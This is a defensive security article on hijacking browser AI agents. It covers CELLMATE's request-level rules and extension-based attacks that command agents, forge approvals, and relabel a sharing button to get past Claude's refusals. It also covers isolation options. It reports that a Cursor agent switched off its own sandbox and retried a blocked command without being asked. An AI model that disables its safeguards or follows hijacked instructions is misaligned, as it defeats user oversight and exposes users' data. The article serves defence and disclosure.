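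Anthropic's low rates and these successes can both be accurate, because its test measures resistance to the attacks in its collection, and an outsider needs only one attack that isn't in the collection yet. Zenity advises assuming that someone will hijack the agent and removing any access it doesn't need.

### Checking web requests instead of clicks

CELLMATE, a research system from Meng and colleagues, is designed to enforce limits that hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent. It blocks actions that the user's task doesn't require, rather than detecting prompt injections.

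Rules about an agent's commands are a poor way to limit what it does, because the commands alone carry almost no meaning. The command "click at 246, 1023" might open an email on one page and delete one on another. The result also changes with screen size, so a rule that permits or forbids those coordinates would be useless.

A rule can block navigation commands by the web address they contain, but an agent can reach the same page by too many other paths for anyone to list and block them all. In an early experiment with Browser Use, Meng and colleagues barred the agent from navigating to Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

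All of those paths end in a request to the website's server. For example, the browser must submit data to GitLab's address for SSH keys to add a key to an account, which would let the key's owner reach the account's code. This is true whether the agent got there by a link, a search result or a misleading button. CELLMATE therefore intercepts the requests, and it works with any agent because it doesn't need to see the agent's commands.

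Each request still has to be matched to an action that a person can write a rule about. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an "agent sitemap", a file that pairs requests with plain names for what they do. On Amazon, a request for the cart page is `ViewCart`, and the request that completes a purchase is `PlaceOrder`. The site's developers, or a third party such as a company's administrator, then write rules that allow an action, deny it, or allow it conditionally.

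For each task, CELLMATE chooses the rules in several steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and names the websites it needs. If the request doesn't identify a site, as in "buy a coffee maker", CELLMATE grants nothing.
2. For each site, the model receives the request and the list of available rules. It picks the smallest set that will do the job and fills in any numbers.
3. The user sees the chosen rules in a dialog and can change them.
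4. After the user approves, the rules stay fixed until the user changes them. CELLMATE blocks requests to sites that the rules don't cover.

The model that picks the rules receives only the user's words and the prepared rules, never a web page, so a prompt injection that the agent encounters later can't widen the agent's permissions.

### A purchase limit of 50 dollars

For the request "view my Amazon cart and check out if the total is under 50 dollars", the model should choose one rule for viewing the cart and another for placing an order, with a maximum of 50 dollars.

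| What the agent tries | Name in Amazon's map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the cart | `ViewCart` | Allowed |
| Adds another item | `UpdateCart` | Blocked, because the task doesn't need it |
| Places an order for $46 | `PlaceOrder` | Allowed |
| Places an order for $64 | `PlaceOrder` | Blocked |

The order request doesn't contain the total, which appears only on the checkout page, so the map also records where to find it on that page. A content script reads the total and sends it to CELLMATE's service worker, which stores it because the checkout page is gone by the time the browser sends the order. When the order request arrives, CELLMATE compares the stored total with 50 and either allows or blocks the request.

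Meng and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could place two orders of $49 each without breaking this rule. CELLMATE can therefore count matching requests and enforce a maximum, so the rule can allow only one order of up to $50.

CELLMATE might also use an outdated total if the agent raises the quantity of an item and checks out immediately. Amazon prevents this by disabling its checkout button until the total is up to date. For sites that don't, Meng and colleagues put a small program between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes.

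The rule depends on the total that CELLMATE reads from the checkout page, so another extension that can edit that page could presumably replace the total with a lower number than Amazon will charge.

### How well CELLMATE worked

Meng and colleagues tested whether models could choose the right rules for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Three models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, picked exactly the right rules in at least 94% of tasks in every category. Some mistakes gave the agent too much access and others too little. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart because the task mentioned a price.

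The models were less reliable with numbers. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value such as a spending limit, they got both the rules and the values right in 26 to 31 cases. A common error was leaving out a value the user had only implied. The approval dialog shows the numbers, so anyone who has set a budget should check the spending limit there first.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues drew on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on browser agents. WASP's attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models, which was too rarely to be informative. So the team wrote 12 scripts that carried out WASP's attacker goals on GitLab directly, as though an injection had already taken over the agent. The goals included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker as a collaborator. The user's tasks were to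 comment on an issue or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

That is strong evidence, but only about attacks that require an action the task's rules don't allow, as all 12 goals did. WASP's other attacks take place on Reddit, where the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing or harassment. Posting is a permitted action there, so Meng and colleagues left those attacks out.

CELLMATE's checks add little delay. A sequence of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE and 14.94 seconds with a map of 100 entries, an increase of 7.25%. With 300 entries the increase was 15%. GitLab documents about 190 functions that a program can call, so a realistic map would have between 100 and 300 entries. An agent usually spends much longer than this waiting for its model.

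### What CELLMATE assumes

CELLMATE doesn't track where data came from. If a task allows the agent to comment on GitLab issues, CELLMATE won't stop a hijacked agent from pasting a secret into a public comment. It also can't yet interpret traffic over WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates.

The system also needs a map for each website. Meng and colleagues built one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 functions, and found the work comparable to writing technical documentation. They expect websites to make their own maps to protect their users. That is plausible for a large shop but less so for a small supplier's order portal. If a map omits an action or describes it wrongly, the user has no more protection than before. Maps also go out of date when a site changes.

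CELLMATE also assumes that no malicious extension installed alongside it interferes with requests. An organisation can come close to guaranteeing this with a policy that allows only approved extensions. Filtering traffic outside the browser would remove the need for this assumption, but it is coarser and can affect other programs.

The last assumption is that the agent only clicks, types and navigates within pages, and can't change browser settings, read local files or use developer tools. An agent that works through an extension with the debugger permission satisfies only part of this assumption. Chrome blocks such an extension from its settings pages, and normally from other extensions' background pages, so a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to switch CELLMATE off or take control of it that way. Whether the extension can read local files depends on a setting, which the user has to turn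 off if the extension is unpacked.

The assumption fails for developer tools because the debugger permission gives an extension access to the DevTools Protocol. Chromium's *Block extension API navigations to devtools scheme pages* stopped ordinary extensions from opening developer-tools pages but exempted those with the debugger permission. If a relay forwards any command it receives, a hijacked agent could use it to read session cookies. Whoever obtained the cookies could then send requests from another computer, where CELLMATE can't check them.

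The agent can still meet the assumption if the relay limits which commands it accepts. A relay that accepts only clicks, typing, scrolling, navigation and screenshots confines the agent to the page, even though the extension itself could do more. Anyone checking a relay's code should confirm that the extension enforces a list of allowed commands, because a hijacked agent can ignore a rule in its instructions. CELLMATE still has to trust the relay, which remains a privileged part of the browser. The 12 GitLab scripts attacked accounts and projects, not CELLMATE, so they don't show how it would fare alongside a relay that passes on every command.

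## Stopping other extensions from commanding the agent

Site lists and confirmations protect the user only if the agent can tell who is giving it instructions. If it accepts messages from another extension as though the user had sent them, that extension gains the agent's powers. In tests published in 2026, researchers read email, shared private files and, in one case, ran a program on the computer, using extensions with access to a single website.

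An agent misused in this way is a confused deputy, a trusted program that another party tricks into misusing its authority. The attacker doesn't have to break into the program if it carries out requests without checking who sent them. Websites have long faced a similar problem called cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is signed in, and the site treats the request as the user's own. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares attacks on browser agents to cross-site request forgery and traces them to inadequate isolation.

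Chrome keeps extensions apart from each other but lets them change web pages. Several agent makers let their own websites send commands to the agent, so an extension that can run a script on the maker's website may be able to send commands too.

### LayerX and the claude.ai website

On April 27, 2026, LayerX reported a flaw of this kind in version 1.0.69 of Claude in Chrome. The extension's manifest used `externally_connectable`, the setting from the Expense Relay example, to accept messages from claude.ai. The extension checked that a message came from that site but not which script had sent it. Chrome can't identify the script, as Oliver Dunk told extension developers, so another extension's code in the page's main world looks the same as Anthropic's own.

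LayerX's test extension had an empty permissions list and a content script that ran on claude.ai. LayerX could use the extension to give Claude any instruction, and got it to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and copy code from a private GitHub repository. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

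Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, but it accepted answers that came through the same channel as the instructions, so the extension could approve its own requests. Claude consistently refused some actions, such as sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got around these refusals by changing the labels on the page so that the sharing button seemed harmless.

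Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the issue and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that code and added approval prompts in Claude's side panel, where LayerX's extension couldn't click. But LayerX found that no prompt appeared if the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking, and that a malicious extension could open a second panel that behaved as though the user had made that choice.

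Koi Security had earlier found that the same extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai, including one that hosted another company's CAPTCHA puzzles. A flaw in the puzzle code let any website the user visited send prompts to Claude, even if no malicious extension was installed. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing*.

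### Manifold Security and forged clicks

As part of its response to LayerX, Anthropic stopped claude.ai from sending the extension arbitrary text. The site could now start only nine fixed tasks that Anthropic had written. One reads the user's Gmail, another their latest Google Doc and its comments, and a third their calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Manifold Security had found a way for other extensions to start these tasks.

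Claude's extension started a task when the user clicked a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check the mark. So another extension could simulate the click, and Claude's extension would treat it as the user's request. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

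Manifold also found that the side panel took its permission mode from its internal address, and that one form of the address turned off all approvals. Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail* presents the two flaws as together allowing silent theft of email. But The Hacker News unpacked the extension and reported that only Claude's extension could build that address, so an attacker would need a further flaw to exploit it. The weakness still deserved a fix, because LayerX had opened a similar panel from outside just two versions before the one Manifold first tested.

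Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the earlier LayerX report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the other report as informative, arguing that the extension uses that address only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Version 1.0.80, released on July 7, still contained the code that Manifold criticised.

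### BragJack and built-in assistants

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the endpoint security company Forever Security extended this kind of attack to five products with a technique called BragJack, described in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*. In each product, a model on the vendor's servers controls software inside the browser, and that software takes commands from a trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet.

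Weizman's extension needed the `declarativeNetRequest` permission, which let it alter network traffic, and permission to change web pages. It used these to put its own code into the trusted page and send commands from there.

| Product | Control of the agent | Local files | Other access | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | $7,000 |
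| Comet | Yes | Yes | Screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | $7,000 |
| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | $600 |

The bounties add up to $20,500. Forever Security demonstrated these flaws and knew of no criminal use of them. Two of the flaws are in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

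The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the Chrome flaw, CVE-2026-0628, a severity score of 8.8. Unit 42, which reported the flaw to Google on October 23, 2025, explains that Chrome deliberately lets extensions change the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special powers. But Gemini's side panel loaded the same site with access to local files, the camera and the microphone, and Chrome failed to keep extensions out of it. For an extension to exploit this, the user only had to open the panel. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) points out that users wouldn't expect a trusted part of Chrome to turn on the camera silently.

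Comet accepted commands from several Perplexity web addresses, including one for a test site with weaker protection than the main site. In the demonstration, the hijacked agent summarised the last five emails in a test account and sent the summary to another address, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*.

Edge's agent has separate modes for thinking and acting, and the attack exploited the switch between them. Microsoft (2026) gave this flaw, CVE-2026-55945, a severity score of only 4.2. Microsoft says that the user has to tap twice on deceptive or invisible elements and that the attack could expose the contents of files, whereas Forever Security lists no clicks and no file access. Microsoft cites the taps as its reason for rating the attack as complex, so the score would presumably be higher if Forever Security is right about the clicks.

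Weizman calls his approach "prompt forcing". Unlike prompt injection, it gives the agent an instruction directly, as if from the user. Anthropic's published attack rates for Claude in Chrome cover malicious page content, so a low rate isn't evidence that it resists commands from other extensions.

### From a browser extension to the whole computer

Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a more serious case in November 2026. Anthropic's Dispatch feature lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the user's computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, so an extension that could run scripts on the site could send tasks too.

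In Weizman's test, the extension asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but went ahead after a follow-up message written as if it came from the user. The approval buttons appeared in the page that the extension controlled, so the extension's script clicked them. The package only opened the Calculator app, but with Claude's permissions it could have stolen files or installed a backdoor.

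Because Dispatch connects devices, the extension could be on a home computer and Claude Desktop on a work laptop signed in to the same account. Weizman describes this case but didn't demonstrate it. He also writes that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack, though he hasn't yet published a test of either.

Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May but closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). In October, it told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. By early November, Anthropic had closed the feature to new users, but some existing users could keep using it, and the researchers said the flaw was still exploitable.

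### Which flaws have fixes

| Flaw | Fix | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from claude.ai subdomains (Koi Security) | Claude in Chrome 1.0.41 | Fixed |
| Commands from any script on claude.ai (LayerX) | Partial fix in 1.0.70, and a limit of nine fixed tasks | Anthropic said a complete fix was pending |
| Forged clicks and the panel's permission mode (Manifold) | None by July 14, 2026 | Both still present in 1.0.80 |
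| CVE-2026-0628 in Chrome | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-55945 in Edge | Edge 150.0.4078.48, July 2026 | Fixed |
| BragJack in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome | No version named | Reportedly fixed, but without details |
| Commands through Dispatch | Anthropic plans to retire the feature | Still exploitable in early November 2026 |

Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* describes all five BragJack flaws as corrected, including those in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude, but dates only Google's and Microsoft's fixes. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the flaws Manifold found. Anthropic had marked its internal report on the forged click as resolved before June 9, yet the code hadn't changed a month later. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported the extension's general release in August, but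 leaving beta doesn't show that these flaws were fixed. Until Anthropic confirms a fix, it is safest to assume that another extension on claude.ai can still start Claude's predefined tasks.

### Trusted addresses and loose approvals

Most of these products accepted a command because it came from the right web address. An address identifies the page but not the script that sent the message. Dispatch made a similar mistake by relying on a login session, which showed that the browser was signed in to the user's account, but not that the user had asked for anything.

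Trusting an address also makes the agent's security depend on every page at that address. Anthropic's extension depended on another company's puzzle code, and Comet depended on a test site. An agent maker may protect its main website well and still leave a weaker page that can command the agent.

Extensions could also get around the approvals. In LayerX's first attack, a general "yes" could count as confirmation even when Claude had asked for something more specific. With Dispatch, the extension controlled both the request and the buttons for approving it. Anthropic's side-panel prompts were better because LayerX's extension couldn't click them, but LayerX could avoid them by opening a panel in a different mode. An approval is useful only if whoever makes the request can't grant the approval or turn it off.

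### Are these flaws vulnerabilities?

Some researchers, including Meng and colleagues, give such flaws low priority because the attacker must first get a malicious extension into the browser, and that extension can already do a lot of harm. Unit 42 acknowledges that people often find extension attacks uninteresting for the same reason.

Anthropic didn't give this reason for closing Manifold's reports. But Anthropic and Microsoft made a related argument about the browsers built into their coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Forever Security had shown that a malicious project could read files elsewhere on the disk. Both companies declined its reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project's folder. Weizman replied that coding agents are unusable without that agreement, so everyone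 gives it.

The argument has some force when the malicious extension has access to every site. Such an extension can read the user's email when the user opens it and send messages from the signed-in account. Weizman himself calls this a serious compromise. Controlling the agent in Edge or Opera Neon may make the extension's attack easier without giving it access to many more accounts.

LayerX's extension could run only on claude.ai, but it used Claude to reach Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. The Chrome flaw gave an extension access to the camera and local files without permission for either, and Dispatch let an extension run commands outside the browser. Koi Security's attack worked even on people who had no malicious extension installed.

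The finders reply that their extensions needed few or no permissions, but this also needs qualifying, because LayerX's extension listed no permissions yet its manifest had to name claude.ai as a site where its script would run. Chrome warns users about this kind of site access, but the warning probably wouldn't worry someone installing a tool to export Claude chats, and few reviewers would expect such a tool to reach the user's email.

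BragJack's two permissions are common but powerful. An ad blocker that has them can already change every page and alter network traffic. Weizman's results are most striking where the agent gave the extension access it didn't have, such as to the camera.

The chance of having a malicious extension isn't negligible. In *Top 5 GenAI Tools Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt Attack, Billions Could Be Affected*, Gispan reports LayerX's finding that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov identified 30 fake AI assistants with more than 260,000 users in total, and several had the Chrome Web Store's Featured badge. An agent may also have installed the extension itself, as Microsoft observed. LayerX and Forever Security sell protection against such threats, so they benefit from emphasising them, but their demonstrations don't depend on how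 common malicious extensions are.

The fairest way to decide whether an attack is a vulnerability in the agent or the browser is to ask whether the extension gains access that its own permissions don't give it. LayerX's attack, Manifold's forged click, the Chrome flaw and Dispatch all qualify, even though the attacker needs an extension first. Whether BragJack qualifies in Edge and Opera Neon depends on how much access the malicious extension already had.

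### Protecting the agent

The agent's profile should contain only the extension the agent needs. The next section describes how to set up such a profile. Ad blockers and other helper extensions should be removed too, because they often have the two permissions that BragJack used. This restriction would have prevented the LayerX, Manifold and BragJack attacks, which all needed a second extension in the same profile.

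A clean profile wouldn't have prevented the Dispatch attack. The commands travelled through the user's Claude account, so the malicious extension could be in any browser signed in to that account. Users who don't need to send tasks from other devices should turn the feature off. Those who do should stay signed out of that account in browsers that have other extensions.

An organisation can block all extensions by default and allow only those it has checked. It can also use the `runtime_blocked_hosts` policy to keep other extensions off the agent maker's website. That should stop the scripts on claude.ai that LayerX and Manifold relied on. If the agent's own extension has to run there, it needs a separate policy entry.

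Someone without a managed browser can check Chrome's extension settings and restrict any extension that can access the agent maker's site. Which sites an extension can access matters more than how many permissions it has. Gispan warns that tools that score extensions by their permissions would rate one like LayerX's as low risk.

Developers have to authenticate the messages their agent accepts. LayerX recommends signing requests and trusting a list of extension IDs instead of websites. Chrome can identify an extension that sends a message directly, but an unpacked copy may have the same ID as the store version.

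Signatures are harder to use when the sender is a web page. If the page holds the signing key, another extension's script in that page may be able to use it. If the server signs requests for anyone who is signed in, the script can request a signature through the user's session. Accepting no commands from web pages is safer. The user can type instructions into the extension's own panel, and a relay can take commands from a companion program that has proved its identity.

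Manifold proposes rejecting clicks that come from scripts. This fix takes one line of code and is worth adding, but it wouldn't stop an extension with the debugger permission, which can send clicks that a page can't distinguish from a person's.

Each approval should cover one action and expire after one use. For example, if the user approves sharing `budget.xlsx` with a colleague, the agent shouldn't be able to use that approval for another file or recipient. The approval prompt should appear where other extensions can't click it. It should also describe what the action will do, not repeat the label on the page, because LayerX was able to change the label. Until an agent has such approvals, users with other extensions installed should leave "Act without asking" off.

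Outside control of the agent can be hard to notice because the agent's actions look like the user's own browsing. VPNCentral's *Agentic AI browsers open a new path for prompt injection* reports that the security company Varonis advises watching for unexpected file reads, suspicious outgoing connections and actions with no clear request from the user. Other warning signs are a side panel that opens by itself and Chrome's debugging banner appearing when the agent should be idle. Claude's red warning about acting without approval can also help, but it appears only after the session has started.

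The user's sent mail isn't a reliable record, since LayerX got Claude to delete the message it had sent. A log of the instructions the agent received is more useful, especially if the agent and its browser can't change it. If the log shows a task that nobody requested or scheduled, the user should stop the agent and disable the other extensions before investigating further.

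## Separating the agent's profile, machine and network

Giving the agent its own browser profile takes a minute and keeps the user's other extensions away from the agent. But a separate profile doesn't protect against malware or an agent that can run commands on the computer. Protecting against these threats requires giving the agent its own operating-system account, virtual machine or remote server.

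| Level | What the agent's browser still shares with the user's own | A misdirected agent or a malicious agent extension | Co-installed extensions | Malware running as the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second profile | The running browser, the operating-system account and the network | Reaches only the agent's logins, if it stays inside the browser | Everyday extensions stay out | No protection |
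| Separate user data directory | The operating-system account and the network | Same as a second profile | Stay out | No protection |
| Separate operating-system account | The operating system and the network | Also loses access to the user's private files | Stay out | Blocked, unless it gains administrator rights |
| Container or virtual machine | The hardware and usually the network; a container also shares the core of the operating system | Has to break out before it can reach the rest of the computer | Stay out | Little protection if it runs under the user's account |
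| Browser hosted elsewhere | Synced data and any accounts used in both places | Has no direct route to the computer or home network | Stay out | Blocked, unless it takes over the user's access to the host |

None of these levels prevents a prompt injection from misdirecting the agent. They limit what the agent can reach afterwards.

### A second profile or user data directory

A second profile keeps the agent's logins and extensions separate from the user's, but Google's *Manage Chrome with multiple profiles* warns that anyone at the computer can switch between profiles. Pages from different profiles also never share a renderer process, the operating-system process that runs a page's code, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*.

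Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed with Atlas that a misdirected agent can carry data between sites, so the number of logins in its profile matters. If the profile is signed in to only one service, the agent has no second account to misuse.

The agent's profile should stay signed out of the user's Google account. Otherwise, Chrome sync can bring in saved passwords and extensions from the user's other devices, though Chromium only syncs extensions from the Chrome Web Store.

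One running copy of Chrome can have several profiles open. To separate the agent further, the user can start Chrome with `--user-data-dir` and the path of a new folder. The agent then gets its own running copy of Chrome, which can't share the folder with another copy, and Chrome encrypts the data there with a different key. The profile path at `chrome://version` shows which folder a browser is using.

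On macOS and Linux, a new user data directory also changes which companion programs the browser can find. Chrome looks there for the native messaging programs registered for a user, so the agent's browser can't find those registered for the everyday one, according to the Extension.js documentation. The relay's companion program has to be registered again, but programs installed for the whole computer remain available. On Windows, a new directory makes no difference because Chrome finds companion programs through the registry, according to Google.

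### Other programs run by the same user

Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* states that neither Chrome nor any other application can defend against software running with the privileges of the user's operating-system account. Such software can read all the account's data, edit configuration files and modify programs. Chrome is therefore not meant to resist attacks from an infected computer or through a debugging port that someone has left open. Chromium also doesn't generally treat an organisation's policies as a security boundary against the local user, except on ChromeOS.

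This affects agents even on a computer with no malware, because many of them can run commands as well as control a browser. A coding agent with a terminal normally runs as the user, so an agent misdirected by a web page could use the terminal to read the everyday profile's folder, even though its own browser uses a different one. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, argues more generally that desktop operating systems weren't really designed for strong boundaries between the things running on one machine.

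Other programs may also be able to use the agent. Island, which sells a browser for companies, examined Anthropic's browser tools for Claude Code and found that any process on the computer could use them on any site the user had open. Island thought the design suited a developer on a personal machine but not a company, partly because it left no log for the IT department.

### A separate operating-system account

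Chromium advises people who share a computer to use a separate operating-system account for each person, and an agent can have its own account too. The operating system then stops programs in the agent's account from reading the user's private files, and programs in the user's account from reading the agent's cookies. This protection fails if a program in either account gains administrator rights, so the agent needs a standard (non-administrator) account. On some systems, other accounts can read parts of the user's home folder, so its permissions are also worth checking.

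If the agent's browser opens on the user's desktop, it may still share the screen and clipboard with the user's programs. Logging in to the agent's account separately avoids this. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a form of separate login designed for agents, in which Windows gives the agent its own account and a session isolated from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows attributes everything in the session to the agent's account, so an administrator can tell the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft announced an early preview in June 2026, but the first release supports only sessions without an interactive desktop, so agents that need a visible browser window can't use it.

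### Containers and virtual machines

Programs in a container have a separate set of files and network settings, but they run on the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. Code that exploits a flaw in that kernel may therefore escape from the container. A virtual machine has its own operating system and kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw there also has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

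Microsoft says a container often needs extra hardening or a stronger sandbox around it when an agent might run hostile code. One option is a micro-VM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and has fewer parts to attack.

A browser agent can encounter hostile code without downloading anything. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could misdirect the agent with a prompt injection and exploit a known browser flaw to take over the browser.

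Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer that nobody uses for daily work. A spare computer with only the agent's accounts is better isolated than a virtual machine signed in to the user's email. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates a separate small computer lower than a virtual machine because it is a real machine with real credentials, but the owner decides which credentials to put on it.

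A virtual machine is much better at containing an agent than at protecting it from other software on the computer. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Desktop started the virtual machine it uses for Cowork. It checked that the disk image existed and had the right version marker, but not whether anyone had changed its contents. Malware running as the user could alter the image and so control the virtual machine every time it started. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574*, which advises upgrading beyond version 1.2278.0, the malware could then reach any folders the computer shared with the virtual machine.

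Running the virtual machine from a separate operating-system account keeps the machine's files away from malware in the user's account. Separate accounts can also be used inside the machine. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a virtual machine in which the agent's main program runs as an unprivileged user and can't see home folders or other processes.

### A browser hosted elsewhere

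A hosted browser runs on a provider's servers, so a misdirected agent has no direct route to the user's files or home network. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Moltworker, a design from the internet company Cloudflare in which the agent runs in a micro-VM that disappears when the task ends. But Moltworker keeps some data in encrypted storage between runs, so a malicious instruction saved there could carry over to the next run.

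The provider now holds the agent's cookies, and anyone who takes over the user's account with the provider may be able to control the browser. An account used on both machines can also link the two, as in the Dispatch attack.

### Limits that work at any level

Microsoft recommends creating accounts, access tokens and data only for the agent, and replacing the credentials regularly. The agent's account should have as few rights as the task allows. An agent that files expense claims needs permission to create claims but not to approve them, and one that looks up sales figures needs only read access. If a service doesn't offer restricted accounts, the user may still be able to share one folder or calendar with the agent's account.

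A network allowlist names the servers that the agent's machine may contact, and a firewall or proxy blocks the rest. The allowlist also applies to the extension and the companion program, which can ignore the agent's own list of sites. The firewall or proxy should run outside the agent's machine, where a hijacked agent can't turn it off.

The firewall's allowlist usually has to include the target website, its sign-in service, the servers that supply its scripts and images, the model provider and the update servers. The user can build the list by running the task with a test account and checking what the firewall blocks. The user should leave out the home or office network, or the agent may be able to open the router's settings page.

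A firewall can normally identify the server a request goes to but not what the request does. Unlike request rules inside the browser, it can't let the agent view a shopping cart while blocking it from placing an order. An attacker may also steal data through an allowed site if the agent can post there and the attacker can read the post.

Shared folders undo much of the benefit of a virtual machine, so it's better to copy in only the files the task needs. Another version of Zenity's calendar attack on Comet led the agent to search the user's files for passwords and send them out. Perplexity responded by blocking the agent from opening local file addresses, according to TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked*. A virtual machine without shared folders would have kept the user's files out of the agent's reach even before that fix.

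Deleting the agent's profile after each task removes its cookies and history, along with any extensions or settings added during the task. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the user can restore a clean snapshot. Neither method undoes changes made elsewhere. Microsoft warns that attackers may keep control through scheduled tasks or new OAuth consents, which let an outside app use an account. The user has to look for those consents in the account's settings.

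### Harm within the agent's own account

Suppose an agent files expense claims from a fresh virtual machine, with its own account and a network allowlist. A prompt injection in a receipt makes it submit a false claim. None of these measures stops the claim, because the expenses site is on the allowlist and submitting claims is the agent's job. The expenses service may not notice either. Microsoft describes a similar problem with stolen credentials, which attackers can use through a service's normal interfaces in ways that resemble legitimate automation.

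The remaining protection has to come from the service or from another person. The expenses system could let the agent save drafts for an employee to submit, or cap the amount it can claim. Email is harder to restrict, but the user could forward only the relevant messages to a mailbox made for the agent, so a misdirected agent would have much less to read.

### Browsers built into coding assistants

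A browser built into another app may not be isolated from the computer it runs on. In October 2026, Help Net Security reported Forever Security's tests of the browsers in five coding assistants. In all five, a web page or local file reached the computer behind the browser. The makers had relaxed rules that ordinary browsers enforce so that the assistant could preview a local project or read what a tab showed.

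| Product | What the product trusted by mistake | Possible result | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A command hidden behind a harmless-looking button | A program runs with the developer's privileges | Fixed on October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | A page's own claim about its address | A fake sign-in form appears under GitHub's address | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on October 13 |
| Codex | Any local page, with no limit to the project folder | A local file reads the rest of the disk | Not fixed; OpenAI had not replied to a report of July 27 |
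| VS Code | Background scripts that its folder check didn't cover | A local file reads the rest of the disk | Not fixed; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Background scripts that its folder check didn't cover | A local file reads the rest of the disk | Fixed, although Anthropic declined Forever Security's report |

Anthropic and Microsoft declined because the developer had already agreed to trust the project's folder. That makes some sense, since a developer who runs a project's code gives it access to the computer anyway. But someone who opens a financial report in a preview pane doesn't expect to run a program.

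Anthropic's decisions were inconsistent. It declined the report that Forever Security filed on July 23 but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day about a similar flaw in Claude Desktop's preview pane. Anthropic rated that flaw 8.7 out of 10, according to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*. After Noma got around the first patch, Anthropic released a fuller fix in version 1.30096.1, which Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates to August.

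The Cursor test exposed a different weakness, which is that the agent could turn off its own sandbox. A sandbox like that is a poor substitute for one of the levels above. The developer had to approve the hidden command with one keypress, and Cursor's sandbox then blocked it. The agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack didn't work every time.

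A separate user data directory wouldn't have prevented the file theft, because the app read the disk with the user's permissions. On Forever Security's machine, the attack collected SSH keys and developer tokens. If the app had been running in a virtual machine that held only the project, the attack could have read only the files there. For people who use Codex or VS Code on their main computer, Weizman recommends listing the projects they have marked as trusted and checking the HTML files in each.

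### Counting what each threat can reach

Suppose a user's daily profile is signed in to 40 services, and the agent needs only the expenses site. In the first setup, the agent works in the daily profile. In the second, it has its own profile under the same operating-system account. In the third, its profile is in a virtual machine that runs under the user's account and has no shared folders. The second and third setups use a new expenses account made for the agent, which brings the total to 41 logins.

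These figures are illustrative and show the most logins that each threat could reach.

| Threat | Daily profile | Agent profile, same operating-system account | Agent profile in a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious extension in the profile the agent uses, with access to all sites | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Misdirected agent that can only use its browser | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Misdirected agent that can also run commands where its browser runs | 40 | 41 | 1 |
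| Malware running as the user on the main computer | 40 | 41 | 41 |

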